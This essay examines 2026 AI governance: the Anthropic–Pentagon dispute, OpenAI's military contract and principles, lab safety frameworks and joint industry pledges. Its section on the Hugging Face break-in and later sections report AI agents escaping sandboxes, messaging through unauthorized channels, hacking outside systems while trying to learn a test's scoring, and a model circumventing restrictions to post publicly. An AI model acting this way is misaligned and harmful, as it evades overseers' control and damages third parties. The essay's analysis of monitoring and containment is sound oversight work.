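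Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Contractors must for now still treat the 2018-law designation as binding in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Lin has permanently blocked the other designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government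 cloud.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

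In this dispute the government used its power to try to remove two safeguards, whereas people who want outside control of AI companies usually expect it to strengthen them. The government can now cite a court ruling when it negotiates with the next supplier.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three limits. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI named four means of securing them:

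- Cloud-only deployment: the models run in the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge" devices such as drones.
- OpenAI's own safety systems: it keeps full discretion over these, including classifiers that it runs and updates.
- Cleared staff: OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the department, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- Contract terms: OpenAI can end the agreement if the government breaks it.

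OpenAI claimed that this gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the department to offer every lab the same terms.

But OpenAI's contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the phrase Anthropic had rejected. Hegseth had just refused Anthropic's two limits, so observers suspected that OpenAI's versions were weaker. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional clauses, under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The two sides agreed that this ruled out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without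 a new agreement.

### What the contract adds to the law

A contract that forbids only what is already illegal adds very little. It gives the supplier a useful right to withdraw if the customer breaks the law, but it does not rule out any lawful use, however dangerous.

The original surveillance terms were close to this. They barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws. Astral Codex Ten argues that those laws have wide loopholes. The government isn't allowed to deliberately collect Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep what it picks up "incidentally" while spying on foreigners and search it for a particular person. It may also buy data from companies and analyse it as it likes, apart from certain phone location records. Until recently it was impractical to read millions of messages, which protected people where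 the law didn't. A capable model removes that protection and could, for example, give every citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

The March clause on purchased data does go beyond the law as the essay describes it, but its wording has weaknesses. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" could leave room for the incidental collection that the government already considers lawful. The new language also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the promise to what those laws require.

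The published terms on weapons are weaker. OpenAI's stated limit is no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", without exceptions. The contract prohibits letting the AI "independently direct" such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". The department therefore decides how much human control its weapons need, and the contract forbids uses that fall short of that level.

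OpenAI replies that the architecture matters more than the wording, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device and OpenAI supplies none. That is a good answer for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but it's less convincing for a system that can stay connected. A model in a data centre could still pick the targets and send them to the weapons, and only the contract and OpenAI's safety systems would be there to prevent it.

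### If the law changes after signing

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes to those rules could not loosen the contract's limits. Astral Codex Ten replies that a contractual promise of lawful use normally follows the law as it changes. The Pentagon can rewrite its weapons directive whenever it wants, whereas only Congress can amend a statute.

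The published text gives OpenAI only partial support. It cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and gives no date. If the department dropped its requirement for human judgment next year, it could say that the limit no longer applied because policy no longer required human control. OpenAI would have to argue that both sides had meant the policy as it stood in February 2026. It might win if the unpublished parts of the contract say so clearly, but the department blacklisted the last supplier that insisted on its own terms.

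### What a supplier can see

A company can enforce a rule only if it learns of a breach. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov. A monitor on the system recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

OpenAI should see more, because its models run in the cloud behind its own classifiers, and it says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. A classifier could catch a request to rank a million Americans by political loyalty, but misuse would be much harder to detect in a request to summarise one person's messages. That request looks the same whether the person is a foreign spy or a journalist in Ohio, and whether or not the analyst is about to send a thousand more. Staff with clearances could investigate further, but they could not tell the public about any classified findings.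 OpenAI also accepts in its later principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

Even so, OpenAI was right to put more weight on technical controls than on the contract. Suppose the department's lawyers concluded that a new surveillance programme was lawful and that the agreement allowed it. The contract would not stop the programme until OpenAI persuaded a judge or ended the deal, whereas a classifier would keep blocking requests while the two sides argued. Anthropic's dispute offers a modest example of a technical control outlasting a contractual one. The department cancelled its contracts, but any copy of Claude still running during the six-month phase-out kept whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into it, because a deployed model doesn't change by itself.

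However, a technical control lasts only as long as the customer tolerates it, and the D.C. Circuit has made having one riskier. The majority worried that Anthropic might deny the department functions it needed by changing future models. OpenAI can already deny functions by updating a classifier. The department agreed to this arrangement and does not object to it now. But if the relationship deteriorated, this safeguard, the one OpenAI is proudest of, would fit the court's description of a supply-chain risk better than anything Anthropic had.

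### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published general principles for its national security and law enforcement work, which it said also covered the existing Pentagon agreement. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped draft them. OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, and it now says the principles do not categorically exclude intelligence or offensive military operations.

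| Subject | Stated limit, February | Published contract text | Principles, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | No unauthorized or unconstrained domestic monitoring; no retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing where law or policy requires human control | No use of force without "appropriate human judgment"; targeting not ruled out |
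| Other high-stakes decisions | No automated high-stakes decisions | No taking over of decisions that require human approval | No automatic decisions on a person's rights, liberty or safety |

The surveillance principle is more specific than the February limit and in places stricter, since it also forbids inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage people. On weapons, OpenAI has moved towards the Pentagon's language. People can exercise "appropriate human judgment" by making informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, without approving each action. A commander could presumably release a swarm of drones to attack tanks within a given valley for two hours and let the drones choose which tanks.

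OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the February restrictions are "consistent with" the principles. That is true if "directing" a weapon means directing it without any human-set limits, but most people who read the February announcement probably took the restrictions to be broader.

OpenAI wants the principles to develop through cases, like common law. Common-law courts, however, publish their decisions so that others can argue from them. OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders will therefore learn of the changes but not the cases behind them.

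In November OpenAI added the principles to its usage policies, so they now bind even national security customers that have exceptions to other rules.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. If a company may decide which lawful operations its software will support, a few executives hold a power over national defence that nobody gave them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders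 had once suggested the department phone them in real time for an exception to a limit. If they did, it was a terrible idea, because a commander under attack can't wait for an executive to answer the phone.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It says in the principles that "OpenAI is not elected," and in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it does not and should not oversee the government. Instead, it offers official oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. Its view that it should not oversee the government is slightly at odds with its February promise to verify independently that the Pentagon keeps within the limits, although a supplier can check compliance with its own contract without claiming to supervise a government.

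Still, a company can decline to sell something without vetoing its use. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and nobody in the California case disputed his right to choose one. If he had only switched vendors, the elected government would have got what it wanted and Anthropic would have lost a customer. The argument from democracy justifies changing suppliers but not forbidding every military contractor to deal with the company.

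It is also weaker on these two subjects than on most military questions. Soldiers sometimes refuse an order to fire on protesters, and a leader who expects them to refuse may never give it. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a robotic force that always obeys would remove that check, and mass surveillance would help the same leader find opponents early. On both subjects, the government is asking to judge its own power over its citizens. Congress is the elected body best placed to limit that power, but Astral Codex Ten knew of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, only the department's directive. OpenAI says it supports legislation on both subjects. Until Congress acts, "all lawful use" leaves the department to set most of the limits on its own autonomous weapons.

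## Promises to hold back dangerous models

In a safety framework, a lab promises to withhold a model, or even stop building it, if the model becomes too dangerous for the lab's existing safeguards. This restricts the lab itself before release, unlike a usage policy, which restricts customers once they have the model.

A lab making this kind of promise first names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make a pathogen for a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, which in this case might be giving real help to someone with only basic scientific training, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the lab holds it back until certain safeguards are in place, such as trained refusals, account monitoring and protection against theft.

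People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a promise to hold back dangerous models. Someone who thinks such models are 20 years away expects the promise to restrict nothing until then, and someone who expects them next year gets a commitment to stop. But the promise fails if the lab sets the threshold too high, if the tests underrate the model, if the safeguards break under attack, or if managers go ahead anyway. If each of those four things independently had a 90% chance of going right, all four would go right only about 66% of the time.

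### OpenAI's two levels

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause severe harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Three areas qualify, and each has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
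| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI that improves AI | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

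When a model reaches the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. It must also protect the model from theft during development. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". For AI that improves AI, a High rating requires only security controls.

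At the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards have to work during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is sensible, because a model that can break into almost anything is dangerous even on the company's own computers. OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

A threshold is useless if nobody can test for it, but the requirement that OpenAI be able to measure a capability leaves out some of the most worrying abilities because they are hard to test for. These include sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in a test), undermining safeguards, and carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI puts them in "research categories", which it promises to study. They do not trigger a halt, although OpenAI lists extra safeguards as possible responses.

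### From test score to decision

OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, equipped with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release. In difficult cases it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers.

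OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks at all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. No score triggers the safeguards automatically. Before it advises OpenAI's leadership, the group also reviews a report that lists the ways harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives no number for this, so a manager who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and one who insists on 1 in a million could both claim to be following it. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is so vague about the level of assurance. The critique also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI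 had no model with such capabilities in 2025, so it didn't have to settle that question until 2026.

The first version of the framework, from 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, argues that they still helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was. Outsiders could see a model go from Low to Medium long before OpenAI had to act.

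### The exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new thresholds, also allows the company to loosen its requirements if another lab releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must publicly acknowledge the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back up its claim to do so.

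The argument for the exception is that if anyone can already get bioweapons help from a careless lab's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help. But the exception would let the least careful lab influence everyone else's standards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 9 when a rival released a similar model at 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 if it judged that this added little risk. If the rival then fell to 2, OpenAI could follow it to 3. OpenAI would remain the more careful of the two, but the public would be much less safe than before.

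The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little risk. But a badly contained OpenAI model would add to the danger even if a rival's model might also escape its developer's control. OpenAI doesn't draw this distinction in the clause, although it could when assessing the overall risk.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the exception. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. Considering baseline risk partly undoes a good feature of the biology threshold, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021 so that danger cannot come to seem normal as every lab's models improve.

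### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

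In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level for the first time, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons but could no longer rule it out. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some insiders who might try to steal the model. A lab can therefore keep a conditional promise either by improving its safeguards or by lowering the standard they must meet.

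Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic now plans to delay a dangerous model only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it publishes regular risk reports and roadmaps that set goals for its safety work. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

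Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company also said that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. These are serious points. If only the most careful lab pauses, the others will build the most powerful models, and the careful lab may lose the money and access to advanced models that its safety research needs.

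Critics reply that Anthropic dropped the pledge for the situation in which it mattered most, when several labs are about level. A lab that is well ahead gives up little by promising to wait. When labs are level, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to stop. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has a similar weakness if it is read as applying only when the rival is likely to finish first. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also warned that without sharp thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

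The change was at least honest. A company that would not stop does less harm by saying so than by letting legislators rely on a promise it won't keep.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. The company also describes an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. It runs regular tests to warn it before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and for some dangers it does the same before large-scale internal use. The company may pause release or development if it lacks adequate safeguards. But it stresses that many of its measures would protect society only if other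 labs adopted them too, a view close to Anthropic's current position.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had foreseen the general problem behind the July 2026 break-in. In the 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But it also listed containment as one argument it might use to show that a model was safe, on the grounds that the model can't do harm because the system gives it no way to act on the outside world.

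OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were involved until 20 July, even though its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the incident, and all three published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. A fairly ordinary goal therefore led to a great deal of harmful activity, without any human telling the agents to hurt anyone.

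The framework's thresholds were poorly suited to this case. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February, but the High rules protect mainly against theft and misuse by customers. The rule on a model's own misbehaviour applies to large-scale internal deployment, and it isn't clear whether even a test with 1,200 agents counts as deployment. The abilities that mattered most, acting alone for long periods and getting around safeguards, were in the research categories.

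The break-in was one of several containment failures at OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of another experimental model after the model repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions. Staff had told it to communicate only through Slack, the workplace messaging service, but it found a way to post publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited internal use. The company found more cases of agents escaping containment as its investigation of the break-in widened, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

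OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research environment. According to Help Net Security, it stopped research in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and let individual projects resume only after assessing them. It also isolated untrusted code more strictly, gave people and programs fewer standing permissions, and extended its monitoring. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

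To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop them. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI had built the system after studying the same incident. The escape of 20 September, which the monitors caught within 15 minutes, is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance.

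### Astra reaches Critical

A few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on its own tests and the opinions of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

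On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The release would probably surprise a reader who remembered only the words "halt further development".

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because its framework doesn't ban the release of Critical models. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified good enough safeguards. After that, it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, both in development and in use. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra almost four weeks before the formal finding. Some of Astra's training and testing continued because it already met the new security standard, while a significant number of other projects stayed paused.

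The defence depends on whether the new standard was a Critical one, and the public can't check this against the framework because OpenAI had left the Critical standard to be written later. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That was a wise plan, because OpenAI would write the rule before knowing which product it would delay. But OpenAI worked out its safeguards while preparing Astra for sale. In early August, according to Khaleej Times, Altman was already saying that the company was working to make Astra generally available, since he didn't think it was a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few."

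OpenAI did restrict Astra at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes safeguards that could slow or stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity, if they detected possible misuse or unauthorized action by the model. OpenAI planned to open the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more users through its defensive security programme.

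The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that when users tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber requests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models difficult tasks and a chance to enter off-limits systems. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to enter them in 56% of comparable tests, whereas Astra kept to its task.

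These results show a large improvement, but they are OpenAI's own and leave plenty of risk. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring and account bans. Still, the refusal rate alone would not justify releasing a model with abilities at this level.

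### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed important work several times in the second half of 2026. Many of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| When | Company | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Internal use of an experimental long-running model | Until it fixed the weaknesses | The model kept trying to get around restrictions |
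| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early results from Astra |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
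| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably OpenAI's most impressive act of restraint, because the company gave up a planned release of a product that customers wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the October release, and OpenAI included the decision in its November account of how it manages risk. The problem was how the model tended to behave, which no capability threshold in OpenAI's framework would have caught. The decision was still consistent with the framework, which calls for evidence that a dangerous model follows instructions.

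Anthropic's six-week delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents, according to the Greek site InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch. If so, it is the only pause in the table that did not follow a visible problem with a model. It was longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses in training, but the three covered different work and are hard to compare.

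OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious lab would not fall behind its rivals. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI has published no figure for the size of the disadvantage.

### Is the new framework finished?

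OpenAI was changing the organization behind its framework before Astra arrived. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). It said that the leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

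Both sides seem to agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate dangers, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. Specialists may well do better work close to the engineers whose models they assess. But the Hugging Face agents combined hacking skill with persistence and an ability to work together, and three groups of specialists could all miss a danger that falls outside their specialties. A single head of safety can prevent this only if she has enough time and staff to assess the dangers together.

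Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. According to The Free Press Journal, the company said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not just a response to the break-in. OpenAI rightly planned to fill two gaps by covering training as well as release and by taking more account of the environments in which models run.

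OpenAI does not appear to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, almost four weeks after it classed Astra as Critical, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Safety Systems* page lists about 20 publications since Astra's release, including new rules for reporting misaligned models and the October Model Spec, but no new Preparedness Framework. For now, anyone who wants to know what OpenAI has promised must read the April 2025 framework alongside later announcements and work out which parts still apply.

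### Safety cases and staged reviews

Among the later announcements, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further than thresholds. It says that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. A threshold rule lets development continue unless a test reveals a dangerous ability, whereas a safety-case rule stops it unless the lab can give good evidence that continuing is safe. Uncertainty therefore counts against the model, as it does when engineers assess a new aircraft.

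OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence about how the lab trains, contains and monitors a model. According to The Indian Express, they include these practices:

- The lab penalizes models that cheat in training, and checks whether they can tell that they are being tested.
- It attacks its own sandboxes with partly trained models to find weaknesses.
- It keeps records of what agents do in storage that nobody can later alter.
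- It runs live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run.

The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not how a lab should use or release the finished model. In its account of 18 November, OpenAI described three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. Once employees start to use the model, the model can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring, as IT之家 reported. External deployment adds the risk of misuse by millions of outside users.

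This fits the events of 2026 much better than a framework focused mainly on release. The July agents would have come under the research rules, and GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to keep to its tasks would have been a reason to stop it at a later review. But OpenAI writes the safety case, reviews it and decides what happens next. A company can always find a confident argument for its own product, so it is much better for someone with no stake in the release to look for flaws. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would assess some of its safety work from within the company, though researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

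OpenAI also wants thresholds that apply to the whole industry. On 30 November it proposed that labs demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass an agreed level of general ability, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor the models. It would measure this ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. That would avoid having to guess in advance which skill will be dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported. Such improvements could make a model much more dangerous with little change in its score.

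### Did the promises make the labs stop?

The best evidence that these promises meant something is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August. Tests suggested that the model might be Critical, and within a day the company had said so publicly and paused some of the work. Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced that conclusion, and the framework relies on holistic judgment, which left the company ample room to rate the model High instead. The classification brought delay, expensive monitoring and worried headlines, which OpenAI would hardly have accepted if the framework meant nothing to it. A written threshold also gives employees a specific question to ask, and makes it harder for managers to say later that nobody had thought about the danger.

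The other pauses are weaker evidence because most of them followed an embarrassing incident. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has many reasons to stop, including lawsuits, regulators, nervous customers and frightened staff, so OpenAI might have done much the same without any framework. Even the August decision on Astra came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so its managers were probably more cautious than they would have been in the spring.

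In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but in the following months it still paused some of its training and delayed new models by six weeks. Its managers evidently didn't need the old promise to make them stop, so a pause doesn't prove that a promise caused it. Such promises may still be useful, because they should matter most when managers want to go ahead, and here the managers had apparently decided to wait.

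I think it is more accurate to say that management chose what to do about Astra. Because of its threshold, OpenAI examined the model closely and admitted what it found, which is valuable. But OpenAI hadn't written down what it had to do next, so managers who also wanted to release the model made that decision. They may have decided well. Astra's safeguards seem much better than those of earlier models, and a few weeks of hard work can make a real difference. But under the same framework, they could have accepted weaker safeguards unless the board or its safety committee stepped in.

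## Pledges made jointly by several labs, and how well they were kept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their first safety frameworks before governments asked for them at any summit. Most other companies that have a framework wrote it after jointly pledging to do so at the 2024 Seoul summit. A joint pledge should stop a careful lab from falling behind its rivals, but only if each signatory can find out whether the others are keeping it. The governments that arranged the pledges mostly provided no way to do that.

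### What the companies signed in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe what the signatories undertook to do:

- attack their own models to find dangers, using both staff and outside experts;
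- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model);
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
- research AI's risks to society;
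- apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens understand it.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not change the commitments.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. The companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

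This is the strongest promise in any of the joint pledges, but each company sets its own level and can make the promise easy to keep by setting that level high. The promise also has no exception for a close race, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February 2026 decision to delay dangerous models only when it has a significant lead.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
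|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 in the end | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them and report on them | Publish a framework and stop if risks become intolerable | Set up internal controls, with auditors and directors to check them |
| Deadline at signing | None | February 2025 for the frameworks | None |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that each company hires |

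### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the two earlier pledges.

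The text is about a page long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks at each company:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
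- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

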